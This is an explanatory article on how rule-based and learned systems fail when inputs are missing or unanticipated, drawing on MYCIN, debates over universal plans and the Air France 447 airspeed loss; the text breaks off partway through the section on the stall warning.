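# How programmed-response AI systems fail when inputs are missing, unanticipated or both

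## Programmed responses and the ways their inputs fail

A programmed response is an action or conclusion that designers have tied in advance to a condition the system can recognise, as when a thermostat turns on the heating below 18 degrees. In the 1970s and 1980s, expert systems stored the working knowledge of doctors and engineers as if-then rules. Autopilots, driverless cars and the software agents that companies build on language models still use programmed responses. Rules appeal largely because people can read and check them. But a programmed response can fail when the system doesn't receive the inputs that reveal the condition, or when a situation arises that the designers didn't anticipate. When two such problems coincide, the result is a compound failure. People often claim that compound failures are worse than single ones.

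Most rule-based systems repeat a short cycle. Sensors or users supply facts, and a program compares them with the condition of every rule, selects one rule whose condition holds, and carries out that rule's action. If no condition holds, the system either halts or uses a fallback, the response its designers supplied for cases where the normal one cannot be used.

The rules are usually shallow. In *Robustness and Transparency in Intelligent Systems*, Davis describes the rules of traditional expert systems as empirical associations, such as that a student with fatigue, fever and a sore throat probably has mononucleosis. Such a rule records that the conclusion tends to follow, but not why. Davis traced brittleness to this omission, writing that performance "can degrade quite sharply with even small variations in problem character", because the rule doesn't specify what would count as a near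 match.

### A delivery robot with four rules

Take an invented delivery robot that travels on pavements. An ultrasonic range sensor measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, and a camera feeds software that reports a person, a red crossing signal or clear pavement. The designers write four rules, and the lowest-numbered one wins if several match:

1. If the range is under 1 metre, stop.
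2. If the camera software reports a person, give way.
3. If it reports a red signal, wait at the kerb.
4. If the range is 1 metre or more and the software reports clear pavement, drive on at walking pace.

They also write two fallbacks. If no rule matches, the robot stops and calls an operator. If the range reading is missing, the robot drives at half speed using only the camera, because a stranded robot blocks the pavement and the camera detects nearly everything there.

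In normal operation, the range sensor reads 8 metres, the software reports clear pavement, and the robot drives on under rule 4. Then a cable works loose. The sensor's electronics report an error, rules 1 and 4 have no range reading to test, and the camera-only fallback takes over. The robot moves slowly, gives way to a pedestrian under rule 2, and delivers its parcel late.

The next day, with the cable repaired, a shopfitter leaves a large pane of glass standing across the pavement. The designers never thought of glass, and no rule mentions it. The camera captures the street behind the pane, so its software reports clear pavement. But ultrasound bounces off glass, so the range drops below 1 metre and rule 1 stops the robot. Rule 1 still applies because its condition depends only on distance.

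If the cable is loose when the robot reaches the pane, the range reading is missing and the robot uses its camera-only fallback. The software reports clear pavement, and the robot drives into the glass at half speed, although it had coped with each problem separately. The fallback was a sensible response to a loose cable on an ordinary street, but it worked without the range sensor, the only instrument that could have detected the pane.

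If the designers had made the robot stop whenever the range reading went missing, it would never have reached the glass. But it would also never have delivered a parcel while the cable was loose, and a robot that stops halfway over a crossing is a hazard. Whether the compound case is worse therefore depends partly on what counts as success. If success is measured by parcels delivered, the always-stop robot already scores zero with the cable loose, so adding the glass cannot lower its score.

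### Missing, wrong and unanticipated inputs

The loose cable is a relatively mild problem because the electronics detect and flag it. Avižienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, distinguish signaled failures, where a mechanism detects the loss and issues a warning, from unsignaled ones. When one component fails, the next receives bad input, so the same distinction applies to inputs. If a missing input is flagged, designers can program the flag to trigger a fallback. The system might stop, hand over to a person, continue with the remaining inputs, or estimate the missing value from those still present (imputation). How far the estimate can be trusted depends on why the value is missing.

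An input that is wrong but not flagged gives the designers no such signal to write a rule for. Suppose a fault freezes the range sensor's output at 8 metres. No input is missing, rule 4 matches, and the robot drives into a glass door. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions another example, in which one software module calculates a temperature in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. The values all arrive on time, and some may look plausible.

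Designers can add checks, for example by comparing two sensors, but Avižienis et al. point out that a detecting mechanism may miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. A false alarm on a sensor makes the system treat a good reading as missing.

People make this mistake too. Davis recounts the second space shuttle mission, STS-2. Meters checked the acidity of the fuel cells' water, which the crew was to drink. The meters read high before launch, and controllers put this down to a familiar, unexplained anomaly. When the oxygen and hydrogen flow meters also read high, they blamed faulty sensors. Once one fuel cell began to fail, they asked the crew to test the water by hand, but the crew was too busy. About an hour after the cell was shut down, engineers recognised a new danger: gas could cross from one side of it to the other and possibly explode. Analysis after the mission showed that the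 acidity meter, whose high reading was the clearest symptom of the fault, had been working correctly. A small particle had blocked a nozzle in the water separator, a fault nobody had planned for, and the water had backed up and flooded the cell.

The pane of glass illustrates a different problem, in which the input is correct but unanticipated. Every instrument works as intended, but the designers did not consider the situation. Davis defines an unanticipated event as one that requires a response nobody has planned and analysed beforehand, such as life-support readings that clearly indicate a malfunction but match no known pattern. Carmakers have a separate standard for this sort of gap. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) addresses hazards that arise from a system's insufficient specification or performance, and leaves faults to ISO 26262. A system may comply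 fully with its specification and still do something unacceptable, and Avižienis et al. note that people may recognise this only from the consequences.

These categories depend on which component receives the input. The view through the glass was a correct but unanticipated input to the camera software. The same event gave rule 4 a wrong and unflagged input, the label "clear pavement". Rules commonly act on a classifier's output in this way. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes how an algorithm that has classified an object can then invoke a set of rules for responding to it, so that a car stops for an animal in its path. If the classifier misses the animal, even a good stopping rule may never run.

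### When the conditions come from training data

A classifier like the robot's is a function that a training procedure fits to examples, each pairing an input x with the desired output y, so nobody writes out its conditions. Hodge and colleagues call the training data "effectively an encoding of the requirements", and it serves the same purpose as the designer's list of conditions in a rule-based system. A situation missing from the data is like a condition missing from the list.

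There are more ways to leave a gap, though. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign falls outside its operating domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is approved to drive. A rare European sign falls inside the domain, but the detector may fail on it because few training images show it. The detector may also miss a sign because of the training settings the developers chose. This last gap has no close counterpart in a written list, because any condition the designers have entered is in the list.

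Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or trained on and the data it receives in use. The probability of receiving input x together with correct output y, written p(x, y), factors into p(x), the probability of receiving x, and p(y|x), the probability that y is the correct output for x. Under *covariate shift*, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. The correct label for any given image hasn't changed, but the model now receives different images, and training fitted the relation between images and labels only where it had examples. If instead the town decided that a flashing green signal now means "wait", p(y|x) would change, which Hodge and colleagues call a concept shift.

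Their list of causes for covariate shift includes blurred cameras and vibrating sensor mounts, as well as fog heavier than the designers expected and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain. A failing sensor and an unfamiliar street look like quite different problems to someone writing rules, but they can be the same kind of event for a learned system. When both happen at once, the shift is larger or stranger, but the definition alone is not enough to predict how much worse the system will perform.

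A learned system also lacks a natural place for a fallback. A rule list can use one when no condition matches, but an ordinary classifier returns one of its labels whatever the input. To know when nothing matches, designers have to add a detector for inputs unlike the training data, which can then alert a human or trigger a safe fallback. Hodge and colleagues want developers to specify the detector's permitted false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, because nobody can test a requirement as vague as "a robust detector".

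### Worse than what?

Suppose the robot's makers test it and find that it succeeds in 90 of 100 trials with the range sensor dead, and in 80 of 100 with the sensor working but odd objects on the pavement. How low must the success rate fall with both problems present before the compound failure counts as worse?

One baseline is the success rate under the *harder single condition*, here 0.80. A compound rate below 0.80 shows that the dead sensor caused some failures beyond those caused by the odd objects. This is a fairly weak finding, because it is expected whenever a dead sensor spoils some of the runs that survive the odd objects.

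The more demanding baseline is the *product of the single success rates*, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the two troubles strike independently, the dead sensor spares 90% of runs and the odd objects spare 80% of those. Pharmacologists use the same arithmetic for pairs of drugs under the name Bliss independence, which *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* states as the product of the two unaffected fractions. A more general version of the formula in *Drug Combinations* contains both baselines:

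E = E₁ + E₂(1 − E₁)(1 − r)

E₁ is the fraction that the stronger agent affects, E₂ is the fraction that the weaker one affects, and r is the correlation between susceptibility to the two. For the robot, E₁ is 0.2 and E₂ is 0.1. With r = 0, the combined failure rate is 0.28, so the success rate is 0.72, the product baseline. With r = 1, the odd objects already spoil every run that the dead sensor would spoil, so the failure rate stays at 0.2 and the success rate at 0.80.

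Since no success rate exceeds 1, the product of the two rates cannot exceed the lower one. Any compound rate below the product is therefore also below the rate for the harder single condition, but the reverse does not hold. A compound rate of 0.77 would be worse than the rate for either trouble alone but better than the 0.72 expected if the troubles were independent. A rate below 0.72 would mean that the two troubles together did more damage than independent troubles would. The glass and the loose cable are an extreme example, because the robot's success rate was 1 with either alone, giving an expected compound rate of 1, but it failed when both were present.

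Even the product of the single-disturbance success rates can mislead as a baseline, because it doesn't account for how much the failures overlap. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) imagine two disturbances that each leave a 75% success rate, where the failures might fall on exactly the same quarter of the trials or on largely different ones. With complete overlap, 75% of trials succeed under both disturbances when each is applied separately, but with no overlap only 50% do. The product is about 56%, so a compound rate of 50% could fall below it even if the disturbances don't interact. Because single success rates don't show the overlap, Sawada and Kasahara, who study robot policies in simulation, run the same trials under each disturbance alone and under all of them together.

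Failures unrelated to either problem also distort the product. If the robot fails in 5 of 100 runs when neither problem is present, and the same 5 runs fail under every condition, multiplying the success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 counts those failures twice. Among the other 95 runs, the success rates are 90/95 and 80/95, which raises the prediction for all 100 from 0.72 to about 0.76. Chance also affects the result. With a true success rate of 0.72, the standard error over 100 trials is between four and five percentage points, so a small shortfall from the product in a small test is weak evidence of anything.

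### Mixed systems and thin records

Most deployed systems mix written rules with learned parts, although the evidence for this comes more from examples than from a full count. Waymo's driverless taxis are a current example. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that proposes trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that layer tests each plan against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws", but it is itself AI-based, so even the checking does not rely only on written rules.

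Tesla has gone further towards learning. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the company replaced its older code with an end-to-end learned design, but argues that people exaggerate the contrast with Waymo. In software agents, the programmed part is often the workflow around a language model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems and found that 68% take at most ten steps before a human intervenes. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, but the teams they interviewed consistently said they accepted less capability in exchange for more control.

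In a mixed system, one visible mistake can have several possible causes. If a driverless car stops in the wrong place, the classifier may have mislabelled something, a rule may have applied where it should not, or a fallback may have run as designed. Outsiders often cannot tell which. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports from companies, but its *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* warns that the data may be incomplete or unverified. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) objects that companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, the crash narrative and whether the vehicle was within its operating domain, meaning the conditions it was supposed to handle.

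Most records of other AI incidents are less detailed. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) finds that most entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on news coverage, have no official investigation report, and it cites critics who say that news coverage generally lacks technical detail. Developers may hold better records, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that outsiders cannot analyse reports that stay inside the company. There is also no agreement on what an incident report is for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) contrasts reports that hold enough for a causal analysis with reports that only identify incidents worth investigating.

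## MYCIN and expert systems given cases outside their knowledge

MYCIN is far better documented than most systems in use today. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections of the blood, and later extended it to meningitis. They published its rules, its arithmetic and a blinded test of its advice, so readers can trace what the program did when a doctor couldn't answer a question or when a patient had an illness its rules hardly covered.

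### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

In a consultation, MYCIN typed questions and the doctor typed short answers. The program worked backwards from whatever it had to decide. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity and tested each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on a fact not yet on record, MYCIN looked for other rules that could establish the fact, and if those failed, it asked the doctor. It asked for laboratory results before trying any rules. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules and 65 clinical parameters, such as the site of a culture or the patient's age.

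Each fact had a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true), and so did nearly every rule. One of Shortliffe's rules places an organism in the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, if it is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic. The rule's certainty factor is 0.8. Suppose the record shows gram-negative at 1.0, rod-shaped at 0.8 and aerobic at 0.6. MYCIN took the lowest of the three as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplied it by the rule's own factor:

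min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.48

If a second rule supported the same conclusion at 0.4, MYCIN combined the two with the same formula as Bliss independence, giving 0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48), or about 0.69.

If the doctor typed UNKNOWN when asked whether the organism was aerobic, MYCIN tried to infer the answer from other rules. If it couldn't, it skipped the Enterobacteriaceae rule, even though two of the rule's three conditions held. A weak answer had the same effect, because a condition of this kind counted as true only if its certainty exceeded 0.2. The rule did not fire with "aerobic" at 0.2, but it fired at 0.21 and gave a conclusion with a certainty of about 0.17. That was itself below the threshold, so the conclusion could not satisfy a condition in any further rule unless other evidence raised its certainty. A later chapter from the MYCIN project, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*,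 explains that the team added the threshold for practical reasons. Without it, the program would have asked doctors too many questions in pursuit of conclusions too weak to matter.

Losing one rule often did little harm, because several rules were usually relevant to the same conclusion. In *Research on Expert Systems*, Buchanan (1981) describes this redundancy as the basic way expert systems coped with uncertainty, and adds that MYCIN notified the user when too many facts were missing for a reliable conclusion. In a sample consultation in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (1978), the doctor enters UNKNOWN for the organism's identity. MYCIN then prompts for the organism's stain and shape, narrows the possibilities to four likely organisms, and recommends gentamicin alone, which covers all four.

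A single contrary finding could do more damage than a missing one. The original formula subtracted opposing evidence from supporting evidence, so if eight or nine rules brought a hypothesis to 0.999, one opposing rule at 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that this occasionally led to wrong inferences. From about 1977 the team divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two factors, which in this case gives 0.199/0.2, or about 0.99. Heckerman and Shortliffe later argued in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks, which rest on ordinary probability theory, overcome many of the remaining limitations.

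### Ten cases of meningitis

MYCIN did very well within its area of knowledge. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared its drug choices with those of doctors for meningitis whose cause the laboratory had not yet identified. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. They had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal and one bacterial case, and one to three viral cases. The researchers ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment that the patients had actually received was included as a tenth set of prescriptions.

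Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
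|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the study is better evidence that the program matched the specialists than that it outperformed them. In the three cases where it failed to get most raters' approval, it had chosen penicillin alone and many of them wanted two drugs. The hospital's own doctors also avoided missing any treatable cause, but they did so by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs at once, and in six cases they used more than the patient needed.

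The results also suggest that MYCIN could cope with some missing evidence. In six of the ten cases, no organism was visible in the smear of spinal fluid, so every prescriber had to rely on indirect signs. Yu and colleagues describe a patient whose purple skin spots were an important clue to meningococcal meningitis. MYCIN would have recommended treatment for the disease even if the examining doctor had missed the spots, because the patient's age and spinal fluid also suggested it. But every patient in the study had meningitis, and people had decided that before anyone ran the program.

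### The cholera patient

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984), one of the founders of AI, called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their designers' original scope and usually didn't detect their own limitations. His example was MYCIN, which, if told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead of cholera long before then. Cholera kills through the loss of fluid in diarrhoea, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid.

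No input was missing in this case. The bacterium was in MYCIN's vocabulary, the doctor had entered it correctly, and the antibiotic was a sensible choice for killing it. According to McCarthy, however, MYCIN could represent things such as bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and treatments, but not illness or death, so it had no way to represent a patient who dies before the course of tablets is over. Its rules were also shallow associations of the kind Davis described, and Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) point out in *Expert Systems* that it had no model of how treatment helps to cure a disease.

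MYCIN's certainty factors measured how strongly its rules supported a conclusion, not whether the rules suited the case. A perfectly certain laboratory result therefore increased the certainty of the advice even when the rules did not suit the case. MYCIN could warn a doctor that it had too few facts, but it had no equivalent warning for a case outside its scope. Buchanan, who led much of the work on the program, listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among the general features of expert systems at the time.

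A wholly new organism was safer in this respect, because the doctor at least learned that something was wrong. Researchers worked out the cause of Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and McCarthy reports that the program replied "unrecognized response" to new bacteria. According to Shortliffe, the program handled an unrecognized answer by looking for a synonym, then for a spelling mistake, and finally displaying some sample answers and repeating the question. The doctor could then type UNKNOWN, which turned an unanticipated input into a missing one. But the remaining rules could only distribute the evidence among the organisms already on the list. Redundancy in the rules could make up for a missing answer, but it couldn't identify an organism that no rule named.

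The cholera example counts less against MYCIN if the user is a physician. McCarthy conceded that a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. When he asked experts whether MYCIN would be fit to sell to doctors, some thought it would be, provided somebody kept it up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limitations. MYCIN never went into routine use.

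### Exceptions that nobody can finish listing

Adding a rule that cholera patients need fluids could repair this failure, and MYCIN's builders wrote many similar exceptions. One rule excluded five named antibiotics for patients with meningitis, and the program also checked for pregnancy, liver disease and age before recommending a drug. But a patient may also vomit up the tablets, take another medicine that interferes with them, or live where the local strain is resistant. Each exception can have its own exceptions, and someone can always think of another.

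McCarthy named this the qualification problem and illustrated it in a 1980 paper with a rowboat. A rule that a rowboat will carry people across a river holds only if the boat has oars, the oars are unbroken, they fit the rowlocks, and so on. A rule that listed every qualification would be nearly useless, since nobody could confirm them all before setting off. McCarthy proposed circumscription, a form of reasoning in which a program assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has, so if nothing indicates a broken oar or any other problem, it concludes that the boat will work.

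People often reason this way, but it means treating missing information as good news. Suppose a prescribing program assumes that patients have no allergy unless their record lists one. The assumption does no harm if the record is complete or the patient has no allergy. It is dangerous only when the record is blank and the patient is allergic, so testing the program on complete records or on patients without allergies would not reveal the problem.

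Even an expert system with a narrow commercial task needed many corrections. Digital Equipment Corporation used R1, later called XCON, to check that orders for its computers were complete and to work out how the parts fitted together. Bobrow and colleagues report that it grew from about 700 rules to about 3,500. Roughly half of the added rules refined its existing knowledge or output, and the rest dealt with new computer models and new tasks. XCON still succeeded, configuring over 97% of orders for one family of machines. The company sold a limited catalogue of parts and employed people to classify each reported error. It could also tolerate discovering an exception by getting an order wrong, whereas a hospital has much less room to learn that way.

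### A response for every situation

In the late 1980s, researchers on robot planning argued over whether a designer could avoid surprises by preparing a response to every situation. A classical planner produces a sequence of steps and has to plan again if something disrupts them. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planner instead generate a single *universal plan*, which specifies what to do next in any situation the robot might be in. In his example, a robot stacked blocks while a baby wandered about knocking them over. Whatever the baby did, the robot would look at the blocks and find its next move in the plan.

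The difficulty is the number of situations. If a system tests n yes-or-no conditions, and every combination is possible, there are 2ⁿ situations. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, turned this into an argument about hardware in 1989. He imagined a circuit of simple two-input gates that reads n sensors and switches a actuators on or off. The number of different universal plans is

(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

because each of the 2ⁿ situations can receive any of 2ᵃ combinations of actions. The number of different circuits with g gates is at most

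16ᵍ × (g + n)^(2g + a)

because there are 16 types of two-input gate, and each of the 2g gate inputs and a actuators can connect to any of g + n signals. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. Setting the two numbers equal gives an estimate of how many gates a typical plan needs. Here are the results for a single actuator, along with the number of pairs of conditions, n(n − 1)/2.

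| Yes-or-no conditions (n) | Pairs of conditions | Situations (2ⁿ) | Gates for a typical plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 | about 20 million |

The column of pairs matters for compound failures. If each condition is one possible problem, a team could review all 435 pairs among 30 problems in a few weeks, but it could never review a billion combinations. Even reviewing the pairs covers only problems somebody has listed, and the delivery robot's designers had not listed panes of glass.

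Rules avoid a combinatorial explosion by grouping situations. A rule that tests k of n two-valued conditions covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ situations, so with 20 conditions, a three-condition rule covers 131,072. If MYCIN's 65 parameters had only two values each, they would still allow about 37 billion billion combinations, yet MYCIN used 200 rules. Each rule assumes that the conditions it doesn't test make no difference to the response, and an exception to the rule is a case where one of them does.

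Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, objected that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary plans, most of which have no pattern. The same reasoning would make vision impossible, because the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit. Ginsberg had given the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (362,880) situations. Chapman replied with Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks it is shown. Its decision-making part has 152 gates, and Chapman showed it handling 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways.

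Blockhead does this with a few movable markers that pick out particular blocks. To free a block from under a pile, it moves a marker to the top of the pile, puts the top block on the table, and repeats. It never identifies which blocks are in the pile, because the task doesn't require it. The markers also serve as memory, so the same view can lead to different actions at different stages, whereas a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense depends only on the current sensor readings.

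Ginsberg had partly foreseen this reply. He conceded that a small circuit could be enough if its sensors delivered nearly finished answers, and complained that another researcher had solved the fruitcake problem by inventing sensors for it. Chapman argued that Blockhead's visual operations were general, except for its ability to read letters. But he had not built the vision system, and the program took its information directly from the simulated blocks.

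Blockhead shows that a large number of situations doesn't by itself make a task hard. It is much weaker evidence about how a program handles surprises, because Chapman knew in advance which distinctions he could ignore. He acknowledged that Pengi, a more ambitious program he had built with Philip Agre, was "blind in the face of certain sorts of novel situations", although he saw this as a limitation of that program and not of the approach. Ginsberg's baby shows why surprises are difficult. If it keeps moving the first block, a person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom. The best choice could depend on whose baby it is, and a rule based only on the blocks takes none of this into account.

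The two sides ended up closer than their titles suggest. Ginsberg accepted that designers could plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies, and objected only to covering every situation. Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) described stored responses as a trade of memory for speed and called both extremes undesirable. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) then distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that mainly store the results of earlier planning. A later theorem supports Ginsberg's doubts about the first kind without relying on arbitrary plans. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) proved that universal plans that are both compact and fast to run cannot satisfy even a weak standard of completeness, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. According to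 *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, an earlier version of this work, dropping either the time limit or the space limit makes the problem trivial.

### Broad knowledge and rules that adapt

If designers can't store a response to every situation, they might give a system something more general to use when its specialised rules run out. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 with this aim. He observed that a human expert who meets an odd case can draw on everyday knowledge, or on an analogy with a quite different subject. He set out to have people write that everyday knowledge down in formal logic. A medical program connected to Cyc could then use common-sense facts, such as the fact that dead patients don't recover.

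McCarthy had warned in 1984 that common sense had proved very difficult to express formally. Lenat's staff worked on Cyc for decades and entered millions of statements by hand. His company, Cycorp, sold applications built on Cyc. Lenat had hoped Cyc would eventually learn most new things by reading, but it never did. It is also hard to tell how much Cyc reduced brittleness. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it could and could not do. Language models have since learned much of the same everyday knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone writing it out as rules.

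In "Escaping Brittleness" (1986), John Holland, a computer scientist known for genetic algorithms, instead blamed the fixed categories and rules that designers supply, which a person has to revise whenever the world departs from them. He proposed a system that produces its own rules and treats them as guesses to be tested. A rule's condition was a string of 0s, 1s and # signs, where # matches either 0 or 1, so a string of 20 symbols with 17 # signs covers the same 131,072 situations as the three-condition rule above. Rules that matched the current situation competed to act. Those that led to rewards gained strength and passed some of it back to the rules that had triggered them, and a genetic algorithm recombined strong rules to make new ones.

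Holland's scheme offered a practical way to handle the qualification problem. A general rule could cover most situations while more specific rules outcompeted it in exceptional ones, so nobody had to list the exceptions beforehand. But the systems were hard to train, because strength passed slowly along long chains of rules, and an over-general rule that earned large rewards in common situations could displace the specific rules needed in rare ones. In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced a version that rated rules by how accurately they predicted their rewards instead of by the size of those rewards. It became the basis for much of the later research, though the field stayed small compared with other kinds of machine learning.

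Holland's method also has to encounter an exception before it can learn a rule for it. A program that plays a game can lose a few hundred times while it learns the right rule, but one that treats cholera would have to learn from patients who died.

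## Air France 447 and the loss of airspeed data

Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The software on the Airbus A330 was conventional flight automation, not AI in the usual sense, but it is a useful case because an official inquiry documented in detail how programmed responses behaved when an input went missing. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigator, draws on flight recorders that had spent 23 months on the seabed. Investigators could reconstruct parts of the sequence to a tenth of a second.

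### From iced probes to manual control

An A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, heated tubes that face into the airflow. The faster the aircraft flies, the higher the pressure in the tube, and a separate computer for each probe calculates the speed from this pressure and the pressure of the surrounding air. If ice crystals enter a tube faster than the heater can clear them, they block it. The measured pressure and the calculated speed then fall, usually for a minute or two. The BEA gives the example of an A330 flying at 272 knots with an indicated speed of 97 knots.

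The designers had planned for bad readings. The flight control computers normally used the middle of the three airspeed readings. If one differed too much from the others, the computers rejected it and averaged the remaining two. If those two also disagreed, the computers rejected both. The computers also had a rule for ice in several probes at once, which applied if the speed they were using fell by more than 30 knots in a second.

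The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes before the trouble began, and two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet through the top of a cloud layer. At about 2:10:04 UTC, two of the three airspeed readings dropped almost together. One drop lasted less than a second, but that was long enough to disconnect the autopilot and trigger the icing rule. The third reading dropped a few seconds later, and the autothrust, which controls engine power, disconnected too.

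The engines then stayed at their current setting, which is a sensible fallback in steady cruise. But the crew had just selected a slightly lower speed, so the autothrust had reduced power. The engine fans were turning at 84% of their reference speed when level flight needed 95%, and 13 seconds passed before a pilot adjusted the thrust.

The icing rule changed the *control law*, the set of rules by which the computers turn movements of the pilot's stick into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, so that a pilot cannot stall the aircraft even by holding the stick fully back. An aircraft stalls when this angle passes a critical value and the wings lose much of their lift. Flight 447 switched to a form of alternate law without this protection and stayed in it until it hit the sea. The computers still managed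 pitch in almost the usual way, but sideways movements of the stick now moved the roll controls directly.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the control law changes |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly, and again three seconds later |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display recovers after 29 seconds; the aircraft has lost about 50 knots |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
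| About 2:11:10 | All three speed displays agree again, and the aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns |
| 2:11:45 | The stall warning stops after 54 seconds, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

A gust rolled the aircraft to the right as the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls responded with large side-to-side control inputs and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The BEA couldn't establish why he kept pulling. It suggests that he was startled, that he had wanted to climb out of the cloud for some time, and that the iced probes had made his altimeter reading drop by about 300 feet. Investigators simulated the first minute without his inputs. The aircraft gradually rolled but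 its pitch and altitude changed little, so losing the speed data did not in itself make it climb or stall.

### The crew as the fallback

After the autopilot disconnected, the remaining fallback was the crew, much as a driverless taxi may call on remote staff. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to turn off the automatic systems, then hold a set nose angle and engine power that would keep the aircraft flying safely at whatever speed resulted. The copilot monitoring the flight said "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the disconnection, but neither he nor his colleague called for the procedure.

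One reason may be that the cockpit display never showed that the airspeed readings were inconsistent. The computers had detected the inconsistency, but the messages listed only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. In the terms of Avižienis et al., the failure was signaled to the computers but was closer to unsignaled for the pilots. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

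Both copilots had practised the procedure in a simulator a few months earlier, but at low altitude and in a scenario that produced no such messages. The BEA thinks this difference may explain why they didn't connect the training with what they saw. The monitoring copilot tried to help by switching his colleague's display to another speed source, a step that appears in several other procedures. But the new source was still iced, and the original one was about to recover.

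### The stall warning that stopped

Under alternate law, pilots have to avoid a stall themselves, and a synthetic voice warns them by repeating "stall". The warning starts when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading exceeds a threshold. That threshold falls as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) rises, because a stall begins at smaller angles at high speed. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the threshold is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle. The warning therefore depends on airspeed data as well as on the angle-of-attack sensors.

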